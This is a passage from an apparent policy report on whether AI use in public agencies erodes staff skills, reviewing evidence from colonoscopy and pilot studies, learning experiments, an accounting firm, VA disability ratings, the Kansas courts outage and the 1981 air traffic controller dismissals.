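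The Norwegian results could hide a small loss, but they are hard to reconcile, for either group, with a loss as large as the Polish study found. The two studies also measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues tested the unaided work of Polish doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the software had been removed. A doctor who expects a green box to appear may look less carefully on days when it doesn't, then start looking carefully again once it has gone for good. For a government that has to switch a system off, such a change of habit would be much less worrying than a lost skill. However, the Norwegian trial used only one AI product, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

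Airline pilots have long worked with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They struggled much more to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display, decide which navigational step came next and recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

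The study did not test the same pilots before their years of automated flying, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), a mathematical model of dependence on AI, treats pilots' failure rates as a measure of decline, which assumes that nearly all of them could once do the tasks. The difference between the pilots' manual and cognitive skills is more informative than the failure rates, because the study tested both in the same people. Pilots seem to keep their manual skills with little practice, but they need regular engagement with the task to stay able to work out what is going on.

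The evidence on experienced professionals consists of one disputed study that found a loss of skill, one trial that found none after the AI was gone, and an older simulator study in which some skills held and others did not. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis published in October, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. This is weak evidence for predicting that a tax inspector with twenty years' experience would lose the ability to inspect.

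### Learners who get the answer from AI

Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence, but most of them test people who are learning something new. Their results therefore apply more to trainee officials than to the officials who would train them.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran one of the largest such experiments, with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the university's business school magazine, one group practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another used a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers and drew on material from teachers, and the control group used only ordinary resources such as textbooks. The experiment took up four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

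The ordinary chatbot raised the students' scores on practice problems by 48 per cent, but they scored 17 per cent lower than the control group on a later exam without it. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and its users' exam results were not detectably different from the control group's. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a synthesis of trials like this one, points out that both groups used the same underlying model. The tutor version differed in having a set of added instructions, which any employer could add too.

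Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something closer to learning on the job. They gave 52 people, mostly with at least four years of coding experience, two tasks in a programming library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for anything, including the finished code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The group with AI scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz and had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

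Screen recordings suggest that quiz scores depended on how participants used the AI. Those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent. Those who handed over the whole task averaged 39 per cent. People who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their errors did worst, at 24 per cent, and were also the slowest. But participants chose how to use the AI, and more curious programmers might have asked better questions and also scored higher without it. Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's advantage to running into errors and solving them alone.

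Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran trials with 1,222 people. In the first, people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and those who had the assistant lost it without warning before the last three problems. They got 57 per cent of those three right, compared with 74 per cent in the control group. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI could have helped some weak participants meet that threshold.

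The second trial fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank, with AI users getting 71 per cent right and the control group 77 per cent. The gap was concentrated among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They got 65 per cent right, while those who had asked for hints got 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. All this happened within about 15 minutes, which is too short a time to forget fractions, so the result is better evidence that people stop trying, or miss some practice, than that they lose an ability.

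Results differ across the experiments. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and they still had an advantage a week later. According to Fan, the students who gained most had asked for explanations, while those who had used AI to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

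The simplest explanation that fits all these results is that people learn the parts of a task they do themselves. This is not yet established because, as Fan notes, researchers have randomised what kind of help people get but never how much of the thinking they do. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) came closer to doing so by making AI help with logic puzzles cheaper for some participants than for others. Participants offered cheaper help used more of it. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who worked more out on their own gained more skill, but both comparisons depend partly on what people chose to do.

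Hardly any of the trials follow people for long. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that results such as those of Bastani, Liu, and Shen and Tamkin do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. One of the longer trials, by Barcaui, found that students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than students who had not.

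School records cover years, but students in them were not randomly assigned to use AI. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used millions of answers from a mathematics learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. FutureEd reports that the share of word problems students answered correctly on supervised tests fell from about 80 per cent to about 60 per cent. Their results did not decline on graphing problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. The pandemic or a general fall in effort should have lowered graphing results too. A working paper on 26,811 Chinese pupils found that AI raised homework scores by 18 per cent and lowered closed-book exam scores by 20 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*.

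Most of these studies used models that are now old. Bastani's students used GPT-4, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers used GPT-4o. Both models made mistakes that users had to catch, and current models make fewer. If people learn partly by correcting errors, a trainee with a better model may get less practice from each task than the participants did.

### The training pipeline in government

AI tends to take over junior work first, because junior tasks are more standard and easier to check, and because beginners gain the most from help in the short run. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* cites a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which AI raised novices' productivity by 34 per cent but barely changed that of the most experienced agents. A manager who saw those figures would give the tool to the trainees.

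Trainees may then learn less, which medical educators have begun to call "never-skilling", or the organisation may stop hiring them. Cottingham (2026), in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, reports three ways never-skilling may happen: students never develop the reasoning because AI supplies the answers, they do not learn when to trust AI, and they lose the habit of checking their own thinking. On hiring, Fan cites two studies, both of private employers, that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI.

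Juniors also lose contact with experts. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, observes that AI makes senior engineers faster but can harm younger workers, who benefit from working alongside them. Beane earlier studied surgical robots in teaching hospitals. In open surgery the senior surgeon needs a trainee's help, but with a robot she can do nearly the whole operation alone. Many trainees therefore mostly watched, even though the hospitals had not decided to train fewer surgeons.

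Something similar could happen to policy officials. Urban (2025), in *Policy professionals may face a skills gap in AI-augmented future*, describes tools in the British civil service that summarise policy papers and sort responses to public consultations. Reading those responses is one way new officials learn who cares about a policy and why. Urban, a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank, argues that automating the basic tasks of early careers makes it harder to develop senior staff. He adds that British officials already change jobs too quickly and that the service does not value expertise enough, so a shortage of experts there in 2035 would be partly due to problems that predate AI.

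Five graduate students at the London School of Economics reached a similar view after discussions with a small group of Bank of England staff. In LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, they suggest that AI often gets about 90 per cent of an analysis right, and that people develop judgement by working on the rest. This is plausible, and would explain why a trainee who only polishes drafts might learn less than one would expect from her output. But neither the students nor Urban measured anyone's skills.

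There is even less evidence for caseworkers and court clerks. Nobody seems to have tested whether clerks who started after their court introduced software for sorting and summarising can do that work without it. The firmest public-sector figure on the supply of new trainees is still the fall of more than half in American federal recruitment in 2025, and politics caused most of that. The effect on training is the same whatever the cause. If an audit office needs ten years to train a recruit to lead an investigation, and hires nobody for four years, it will notice no shortage of leaders in the first decade but will then go four years without any new ones.

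There are also good reasons to doubt that automating junior work will stop people from learning the job. Earlier technologies also took over juniors' drudgery, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the new evidence of deskilling with a large body of research on such technologies that points the other way. Lawyers still learn the law, although databases have replaced most of their time in libraries. Some junior work teaches very little, and a trainee who spends less time copying case numbers may spend more time in hearings. AI can also teach. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than those who trained without it, although the comparison involved only six people.

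Whether automation stops new officials from becoming experts probably depends on what managers do with the time it saves. If they use it to give new officials supervised practice on harder cases, those officials could become experts sooner than before. The Dutch and British savings plans suggest that many managers will be told to employ fewer people instead.

### How fast organisations forget

An organisation can know how to do something that none of its members could do alone. Economists have tried to measure how quickly such knowledge fades, mostly in factories, where output and labour are easy to count.

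Their method starts from the learning curve. In many factories, the labour needed per unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units built doubles. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace that running total with a stock of experience that shrinks over time:

experience this month = (1 − δ) × experience last month + units built last month

Here δ, the depreciation rate, is the share of experience that disappears each month. The researchers look for the value of δ that best predicts how many hours each unit took. This works only if output has gone up and down, because hours per unit will rise during a slump in production if experience fades and stay low if it doesn't.

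Production of Lockheed's TriStar airliner slumped in the 1970s. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that the labour needed for each aircraft rose when production fell, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Benkard's estimates imply that the company lost about 39 per cent of its experience each year. At that rate, if production stopped, 61 per cent would remain after one year and about 8 per cent (0.61⁵) after five.

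If each doubling of experience saves a fifth of the labour, a typical figure in manufacturing, a workforce that lost 92 per cent of its experience would need about 2.2 times as many hours per unit. This is a serious loss, but productivity would fall by much less than 92 per cent, and the workers could still build the aircraft.

Estimates of how fast experience is lost vary widely, even for the same product. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, and estimated that the yards lost roughly a quarter of their experience every month, which would leave only about 3 per cent after a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data on the yards and found a much lower rate, roughly 4 to 6 per cent a month. That is close to Benkard's figure, which works out at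 about 4 per cent a month.

An office that adopts AI usually still handles some cases by hand, so its experience shrinks more slowly and does not fall to zero. Suppose a registry's experience is stable until AI takes over nine cases in ten. At Benkard's rate, about 18 per cent of the old experience would be left after five years, and the level would eventually settle at 10 per cent. Under the same assumption about learning, each case done by hand after five years would take about 75 per cent longer than it used to.

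These calculations illustrate the mechanism but are not forecasts for a court. Lockheed laid workers off when orders fell, and wartime shipyards had very high turnover. Most civil servants stay longer and leave files behind, which should slow forgetting. If 10 per cent of experience were lost each year, 59 per cent would remain after five years of complete disuse, and the work would take less than a fifth longer. But forgetting could also do more damage in these offices, because some of their skills, such as persuading a frightened accountant to testify, are harder to write down than the design of a ship. Whether organisational forgetting would delay a restoring government for weeks or years depends on the rate of loss, which researchers do not seem to have estimated for any audit office, court or detective unit.

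The best evidence on lost experience in government concerns people leaving. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly won an election with towns where it narrowly lost. These towns should otherwise be much alike, so the comparison is close to an experiment. New parties replaced many more municipal staff, both managers and ordinary employees, than parties that stayed in office. Test scores in town-run schools were then 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower where the party had changed. Schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns showed no such fall, so the change of party is unlikely to have harmed pupils in some other way, such as through the local economy.

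The Brazilian drop is small for such an upheaval, but it reflects the replacement of staff, including school heads, in posts that were filled again. Abolishing posts because software does the work would leave a different and possibly larger gap. Teaching is also a common skill, so a mayor can find another teacher in town but could hardly find another specialist in procurement fraud. The study does show that losing experienced staff can measurably harm a public service even when their posts are refilled, which matters for any new government tempted to dismiss everyone who worked for the old one.

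An organisation can lose a skill even when nobody leaves, as one accounting firm did without noticing while its software did the work. In The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, Michael Karanicolas, a law professor at Dalhousie University in Canada, warns that American agencies are shedding "a generation's worth of human subject-matter expertise" in favour of automated systems. He adds that an agency might need that expertise again even without a political crisis. For example, if a court ruled that an AI system used in enforcement was unreliable, years of cases that depended on it could be in doubt, and someone would have to review them.

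### Auditors, court registrars and detectives

No published study appears to have tested how well public officials work without AI before and after their office adopted it. The closest design for legal work is a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, in which junior and expert patent lawyers draft and criticise documents with and without AI in two rounds, three months apart. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that a ministry could copy. An organisation would give a checking tool to its teams in random order and regularly test how well they work without it. Teams still waiting for the tool would provide the comparison. Some teams, chosen at random, would also receive extra training to see whether it replaces the lost practice. Any tax office planning to introduce AI in stages could do this at little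 extra cost.

Until someone does, the findings from other fields have to be applied job by job, and they fit some jobs much better than others.

An auditor searches thousands of payments for the few that are wrong, much as a doctor searches for polyps during a colonoscopy, and software can flag suspicious payments for her. The Norwegian results suggest that an experienced auditor who lost the software would search about as well as she did before using it. But NIK's findings against the Justice Fund came from working out which documents to compare. That skill is closer to working out what is going on in a cockpit, which pilots retained poorly, and to finding errors in code, which programmers learned less well with AI. The risk is greatest for auditors who have only ever followed up flags, because they may not know what else to look for.

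Experiments on students provide little evidence about a court registrar. Much of her work follows written rules, and a competent newcomer could learn from them how to register a claim or calculate a deadline. Her more valuable knowledge is her part of the court's institutional memory, such as which cases belong together. That knowledge is lost when she retires, or never forms if software has always linked the cases. Research on organisational forgetting and staff turnover is more relevant to this kind of loss, though a registry that keeps good records should lose knowledge more slowly than a shipyard. Much would depend on whether staff can still search those records when the AI system is switched off.

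Detectives' skills are the hardest to match to the evidence. Detectives keep practising interviewing as long as they question suspects themselves, so software that writes their reports should do that skill little harm. AI that searches phone records and bank accounts and proposes the next line of inquiry takes over more of the thinking, including deciding what to do next, which the pilots had particular trouble with. Detectives also get much less practice than endoscopists, who may do several hundred examinations a year. A detective might work on only a handful of large corruption cases in a career, and if AI does most of the analysis in two of them, she may lose a large part of her career's practice at it.

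## Would anyone notice the loss while it builds up?

A detective who loses practice in this way may not realise it, and her superiors may not either. If somebody noticed early, the police could give her more cases to analyse herself while experienced colleagues were still there to help. The argument about restoration depends on nobody noticing until it is too late.

An essay published by Social Europe in June 2026 argues for this assumption. It says that ministries, courts and regulators judge themselves almost entirely by output, such as the number of cases they close, and that AI is good at keeping output up. AI does save time at first. In a British government trial, an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day each. But once fewer people can produce the same output, managers cut posts, starting with the junior ones whose work AI can do most easily. Output stays level,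 so managers see no problem, even though the office has stopped producing its own future experts. When the AI system eventually makes a serious mistake, too few people are left to catch it.

Nobody has much reason to look for the decline either. A manager who automates a team meets a budget target this year, and whoever is in charge later has to deal with the consequences. According to the essay, no one is accountable for whether the office could still work without the system in five years. The essay proposes a "dependency index" to track the gap between what staff can do with AI and without it.

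Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that AI also makes output weaker evidence of skill. A clear case note used to be a fairly good sign that a caseworker understood the case, because she had to understand it to write the note. A note drafted by AI may be clearer without showing that she understands the case. The first effects of lost capacity can therefore look like improvements, such as tidier reports and faster decisions. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes measurements of how often this happens.

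### The accounting firm

The best-documented case comes from a private firm. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied an accounting company in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Between 2016 and 2020 they held 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked there. They had set out to study automation in general and discovered the loss of skill by accident.

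The skill was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. A company writes off part of their value each year, but the amount in its accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return. An accountant has to track the difference, because it builds up over the years and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

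In 2008 the firm introduced a program that did most of this for them. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest and produced the tax report. It was very reliable. It also suggested answers to questions from the tax office, and one accountant copied and pasted these answers into her replies. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports but gradually stopped checking them.

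The firm had taken some precautions. The program could explain its calculations, and one accountant attended outside courses and passed the material on to colleagues. But the others seldom opened the explanations, and one recalled not paying attention during training because the software would apply the new rules anyway. Managers never assessed what anyone knew.

In 2015 the managers withdrew the program, although it worked well, because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole company. The new system had no function for fixed assets. The accountant who had attended the courses left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking why figures in the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences in depreciation, because the old program had done this automatically and the accountants did not know it was necessary. The firm had to bring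 in consultants from the program's vendor to correct the reports.

An earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), adds that the accountants had asked for certain features in the new system before the switch, but could not ask for everything they needed because they did not know everything the old program did. One of them had never learned the skill, because she had never done the work without the program.

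The firm rebuilt the skill. Accountants worked out the old program's logic from its forms, studied the tax rules and wrote manuals. Managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

This is strong evidence that a loss can go unnoticed for years. It also suggests that the Social Europe essay is too optimistic in assuming that people, unlike institutions, can sense when they rely too much on a tool. The accountants did not sense this, and one told the researchers that she had not been worried at all. Personnel records would not have revealed the loss either, since the two accountants who handled most of this work had been at the firm for 8 and 15 years.

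But a manager could easily have found the loss by looking for it. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, once asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, and the accountant answered that they came from the program's report. Anyone could have asked that question years earlier.

The study relies on people's memories rather than tests of their skill, and it covers only one firm, so it cannot show how common such losses are. Firms whose staff kept their skills would have had no such crisis for researchers to find. The tax agency and the clients, all outside the firm, found the errors. They had their own reasons to check the figures and could insist on an answer. An appeal court can check a lower court in the same way, and an audit office can check a ministry, unless the government has captured the appeal court or the audit office.

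### Veterans' disability ratings

Many public offices leave the final decision to a person and record how often she overrules the software. The experience of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) suggests that this record is not a good way to check whether staff still think for themselves.

VA employees called raters rate each veteran's disability as a percentage, which affects the veteran's monthly payment. Software suggests a percentage based on the symptoms the rater enters. *Robo-Bureaucrats* (Bailey, 2016) cites a Wall Street Journal report that raters overrode the software in less than 2 per cent of 1.4 million decisions in 2014.

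The override rate depends on both how often the software is wrong and how often the raters catch its errors, so neither can be worked out from the override rate alone. If the software was wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the raters caught every error, they would have overridden 2 per cent of its suggestions and let no wrong ratings through. If it was wrong in 20 per cent of cases and they caught only one error in ten, they would still have overridden 2 per cent, but about 250,000 wrong ratings would have got through.

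Skilled raters may also have seen errors and kept quiet. The system reported every override to VA's central office, and raters told the Journal that this gave them a reason to accept its suggestions. VA officials said they used the reports to find defects and training needs. Krause's *WSJ Says New VA Disability Calculators Too Veteran Friendly* quotes the Journal's account of an experiment by Mark Adams, who had reviewed claims for more than two decades. Adams picked a mental health case at random, entered only the symptoms the veteran had reported, and got a rating of 70 per cent. He then spent an hour adding evidence from the file, including treatment records that did not support such severe symptoms. The program again suggested 70 per cent, but Adams thought a human rater would have decided on 30.

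Krause, who writes a blog for disabled veterans, instead took the low override rate as a sign that the software worked. One case is not enough to show which conclusion is right. But Adams still had the skill to disagree with the software, so a low override rate doesn't necessarily mean that staff have lost their skills.

Figures for 2024 suggest that raters still rarely overrule the calculator. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined six months of that year and estimated that staff overrode the system's warnings and calculations 50,800 times. In about 12,600 of these cases, they changed the calculator's diagnostic code or percentage. VA processed about 2.5 million claims in the full fiscal year, which implies roughly one such change per hundred claims. The 2014 figures counted decisions rather than claims, so the two rates are not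 directly comparable.

By then VA had largely stopped checking the overrides. In January 2018 it had told quality teams in its local offices to review them. A year later it dropped the procedures, after finding that the lists were slow to sort and most overrides were correct, and in July 2020 it ended the duty. When the inspectors visited four offices, three still had overrides from 2017 waiting for review, and one office reported a queue of more than 15,000. Some employees did not know that the review tools existed. Others said they believed they were doing overrides correctly because they had heard no criticism.

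Niu wants organisations to be able to audit which evidence an AI system shows or leaves out, and what happens when staff disagree with it. VA had recorded staff's disagreements for years, but such records can only serve as a warning if someone reads them.

The inspectors found that about a fifth of the overrides for two types of warning were unjustified, so an override does not prove skill either. All 24 of the sampled changes to the calculator's results were justified, although VA's own evaluation had found only about 64 per cent of such changes accurate. But the inspectors examined only cases in which staff had disagreed with the software. A rater who has lost her skill is more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, and detecting that requires checking the suggestions that staff accepted.

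Another audit came closer to doing this. It examined a VA system that collects blood pressure readings from medical records into a summary for a rater to review. *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023) found that the system contributed to inaccurate ratings in 27 per cent of high blood pressure claims. The auditors sampled the summaries in batches of only 30, so the error rate is imprecise, but staff review plainly did not catch every error. Some raters did catch mistakes. Anderson, a former rater, told The War Horse that he often had to find what an automated tool had missed.

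VA's output would not have shown any of this. *VA breaks records for veterans served despite slowing hiring* (Government Executive, 2024) reports that VA processed 27 per cent more disability claims in fiscal 2024 than the year before while slowing its hiring. Social Europe warns about this pattern, but one would also expect it if good software were helping skilled staff.

### Courts without their computers

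An unplanned outage can show what staff can do without a system. In October 2023, affiliates of a Russia-based ransomware group broke into the Kansas courts' computers, as Chief Justice Marla Luckert recounted in *State of the Judiciary* (2024). Technicians disconnected systems across the state to contain the attack. Courts in 104 of the 105 counties returned to paper, while Johnson County, the most populous, had its own system and carried on as before.

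The courts worked on paper for about twelve weeks. They accepted documents by hand, post and fax, and many employees gave up evenings, weekends and holidays. Some lawyers had never filed on paper. The Kansas Judicial Branch's *Supreme Court says state courts will stay open* (2023) directed them, and anyone who needed a refresher, to forms and guidance on another organization's website.

Staff could accept new documents by hand but could not replace information that existed only on the computers. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the public could not see many court records during the outage because courts had recently been keeping them only in digital form. The Kansas Judicial Branch's *Judicial branch working on phased recovery* lists case tracking, property sales, background checks and checks for conflicts of interest among the tasks that needed the missing data. As a stopgap, the administration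 planned to set up terminals where employees and volunteers would look up records for courts around the state.

The technicians had working backups, but they restored the case management system more slowly than planned, in stages from December. Electronic filing returned in January, although lawyers still had to start new cases on paper for a time, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Judicial branch reaches another milestone*. Clerks then had to enter everything that had arrived on paper. The Kansas Judicial Branch's *Kansas district courts finish working through backlog* describes how some offices shortened their opening hours to make time for this, and how a team of about a dozen clerks helped courts that were behind. The clerks finished by May 2024, so three months on paper led to roughly four more months of catching up. Luckert told legislators that the courts needed at least $2.6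 million more to recover, including money for better security and three new cybersecurity posts, Hanna reported in *Top official says Kansas courts need at least $2.6 million*.

The courts had no warning and still kept working, which is encouraging evidence about fallback capacity. But the outage took away filing and records, and did not test whether staff could do work that software had been doing for them. Judges and clerks had presumably been reading the files themselves until the outage, and many clerks probably remembered working on paper. A court where AI had sorted and summarised cases for ten years would face a much harder test. The clerks also knew that the system would return, so they could postpone some of the work. A government restoring checks on power could not postpone that work if it had to give up an untrustworthy system for good.

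The Dutch prosecution service had a shorter interruption in 2025. In July it disconnected its internal systems from the internet after a warning about a weakness in its Citrix remote-access software, and it began to reconnect them in August. Staff used paper and post to exchange documents with courts and lawyers. The interruption tested whether prosecutors could send a file without email, which is much easier than building a corruption case without software that searches the evidence.

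### Warnings that governments ignore

A government can see that it is running short of experienced people without waiting for an outage, by looking at its vacancies, the age and length of service of its staff, and the number of trainees it hires. Unions complain about workloads, staff surveys cover training, and auditors publish reports. The press widely covered the American federal job losses of 2025, and analysts soon calculated how many people had left and how few had joined. Luckert described both the cyberattack and a severe shortage of lawyers in rural areas in her speech to the Kansas legislature.

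Members of the public notice errors too. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* describes a veteran whose rejection letter mentioned medical problems unrelated to his case. He concluded that someone had copied text from another veteran's letter. Such complaints are useful warnings, but each person sees only his own letter, so someone has to collect the complaints and look for a pattern.

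These signs seriously weaken the claim that the loss would come as a surprise. Anyone with an audit office's personnel records can predict years ahead that a gap in hiring will leave it short of lead investigators. But the prediction might not lead anyone to act. Poland's justice ministry left the Justice Fund's unit short of staff despite repeated audit warnings. In such cases, Social Europe's point about accountability explains more than its point about measurement. The people in charge could see the shortage, but fixing it would have taken money and effort, and the benefits would have gone largely to their successors.

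Audits can prompt a response, but it often comes late. In April 2026, VA accepted all the recommendations on overrides, and it plans to bring back regular reviews with feedback for individual employees. It had stopped requiring its quality teams to do these reviews almost six years earlier. A government with a single term to restore checks on power could not wait that long to learn what its staff were unable to do.

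### Skills that leave no record

Personnel records are much less useful for judging what staff can do on their own, because they count years of employment rather than years of practice. Suppose a court registry has twenty clerks who have worked there for twelve years on average. Its records would look just as reassuring if software had sorted all the cases for the last eight years. Surveys might not reveal the problem either, because people who have lost a skill can remain confident in it, as the accountants did.

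Tacit knowledge is especially hard to track. When an experienced clerk retires, her manager may not know what the registry has lost, and her successor cannot report the loss of knowledge he never knew she had.

The loss of the ability to investigate powerful people may be the hardest to notice. If a tax office gets worse at its job, it will send out more wrong bills, and some taxpayers will complain. But a captured prosecution service may bring no cases against ministers for years, and this would look the same whether its prosecutors had lost the skill or had been ordered not to use it. Ordinary fraud trials give some indication, since they need many of the same skills and judges can reject weak charges, but they do not show whether anyone can still trace money through a ministry whose officials are hiding it. A government that benefits from the lack of such cases has little reason to find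 out, so the first proper test may come when its successor tries to bring one.

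## How long has rebuilding taken after purges and mass dismissals?

A new government whose prosecutors cannot trace money through a ministry has to find or train people who can. A delay of one year would be manageable, but if the work takes ten, the government may lose office before it is done. No country has yet had to rebuild a service after AI replaced its staff, so the nearest evidence comes from governments that dismissed or drove out trained staff in large numbers. In several of these cases, staff numbers recovered years before the service had enough people who could do the job unaided.

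### American air traffic controllers

On 3 August 1981, most US air traffic controllers went on strike illegally. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and fired those who stayed out. About 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers, or two thirds, had walked out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation *Air Traffic Control System*.

Air traffic controllers do not restrain anyone's power, but their mass dismissal is the best documented. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs them, certifies each controller. Auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, spent a decade after the dismissal counting how many controllers could work every position in their area without supervision.

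The FAA predicted that rebuilding would take two years, according to Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike*, a contemporary account based on a talk by an economist who worked with the union. Magnuson's *Turbulence in the Tower*, Time magazine's report from that August, describes the plan behind such predictions. Drew Lewis, the transport secretary, thought the old system might have had 3,000 controllers too many, and expected to need 7,500 new ones. The FAA's academy in Oklahoma City was considering triple shifts, six days a week, which would produce more than 5,500 graduates a year at the normal failure rate of 20 per cent.

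The academy fell far short of this. *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998), a collection of studies by FAA staff, reports that the academy took in 13,533 people in the four years after the strike. *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986), testimony to Congress on GAO's behalf, reports that 58 per cent of new recruits passed. Together these figures imply fewer than 2,000 graduates a year.

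The FAA had plenty of applicants, and gave its aptitude test more than 400,000 times between 1981 and 1992, but hiring and training them was slow. In 1988, hiring a trainee took 18 months on average, partly because of medical and background checks. The FAA then reorganised the process and cut this to about six weeks. Academy graduates still had to learn the airspace they would control, partly by directing live traffic under supervision. This took about three years on average at the centres that handle flights between airports, and some trainees needed six years or more. About 72 per cent of the graduates sent to these centres eventually qualified, as did 84 per cent of those sent to airports.

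GAO reported in 1988 that 56 per cent of the people who entered training had historically never become fully certified. At that rate, the FAA needed around 18,600 recruits to replace the roughly 8,200 certified controllers it had lost through the strike, even if nobody else retired or resigned. The expectation that this would take two years therefore seems unrealistic.

Haste may also have lowered quality. In the first years the FAA had ambitious hiring targets and sent a few people to the academy with test scores as low as 70, while in the late 1980s the minimum was between about 85 and 95. Over the same period, the share of graduates who qualified at the centres rose from about 65 per cent to more than 80. Better recruits may not explain that rise, because Broach found that entry test scores did not predict who would succeed in field training, and the FAA had also changed the training.

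How long the recovery took depends on which controllers one counts. In September 1990, nine years after the strike, the FAA had 17,200 controllers, which GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) called comparable to the level before the strike. But that total included about 2,200 first-line supervisors, and the pre-strike count of 16,200 did not. Without them, the 1990 total was about 15,000. The number of fully certified controllers fell from 13,200 to about 5,000 after the strike (McLure's testimony gives 3,400) and had recovered only to 10,800 by 1990. The FAA was adding about 500 a year, so it would have needed almost five more years to close the gap.

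Broach dates the end of the recovery to mid-1992, when the FAA no longer needed to hire on a large scale. By then the FAA had also lowered its standard for adequate staffing. GAO's *FAA's Air Traffic Controller Staffing Standards* found that after the strike the agency stopped staffing for its busiest hours and provided only minimum levels. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) put the workforce ten years after the strike at 4 per cent below the FAA's own goal. Rob Mark, a former controller, dismisses the claim of full staffing in 1992 as "smoke and mirrors". In *ATC*, a podcast for the strike's 45th anniversary, he points out that the FAA was still about 1,500 controllers short of its target in April 2026 (Mark 2026). The present shortage is poor evidence of the strike's effects, though, because later decisions matter at least as much, such as hiring only about 100 controllers a year from 1992 to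 1997. The number employed before the strike may also be too strict a target, since the FAA believed even then that it had more controllers than it needed.

Flights recovered much sooner than staffing. In the weeks after the strike, the system could handle only 75 to 83 per cent of the airline flights scheduled before the strike. Supervisors and controllers who had not joined the strike kept it going, and the government began to close small airport towers to free more staff. The FAA lifted the last special restrictions in December 1983, 28 months after the strike, whereas Lewis had said it would take up to 21 months. By this measure, a service that lost two thirds of its staff was working again well within one presidential term. This is a serious counterexample to the claim that rebuilding takes too long for a government trying to restore checks on power.

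But the service had much less spare capacity. By September 1985 the New York centre had replaced only 57 of the 243 certified controllers it had lost, and its staff worked 54,000 hours of overtime that year. In later testimony to Congress, *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing Issues*, McLure (1986) calculated that the 20 main centres would need about nine more years to reach their staffing standard at the current pace. GAO's consultant, the Flight Safety Foundation, concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike. The FAA's head replied that all the agency's safety indicators were positive and refused to restrict traffic again. Most of the controllers, supervisors and managers whom GAO surveyed rated the system's safety as adequate or better, though many complained of overwork.

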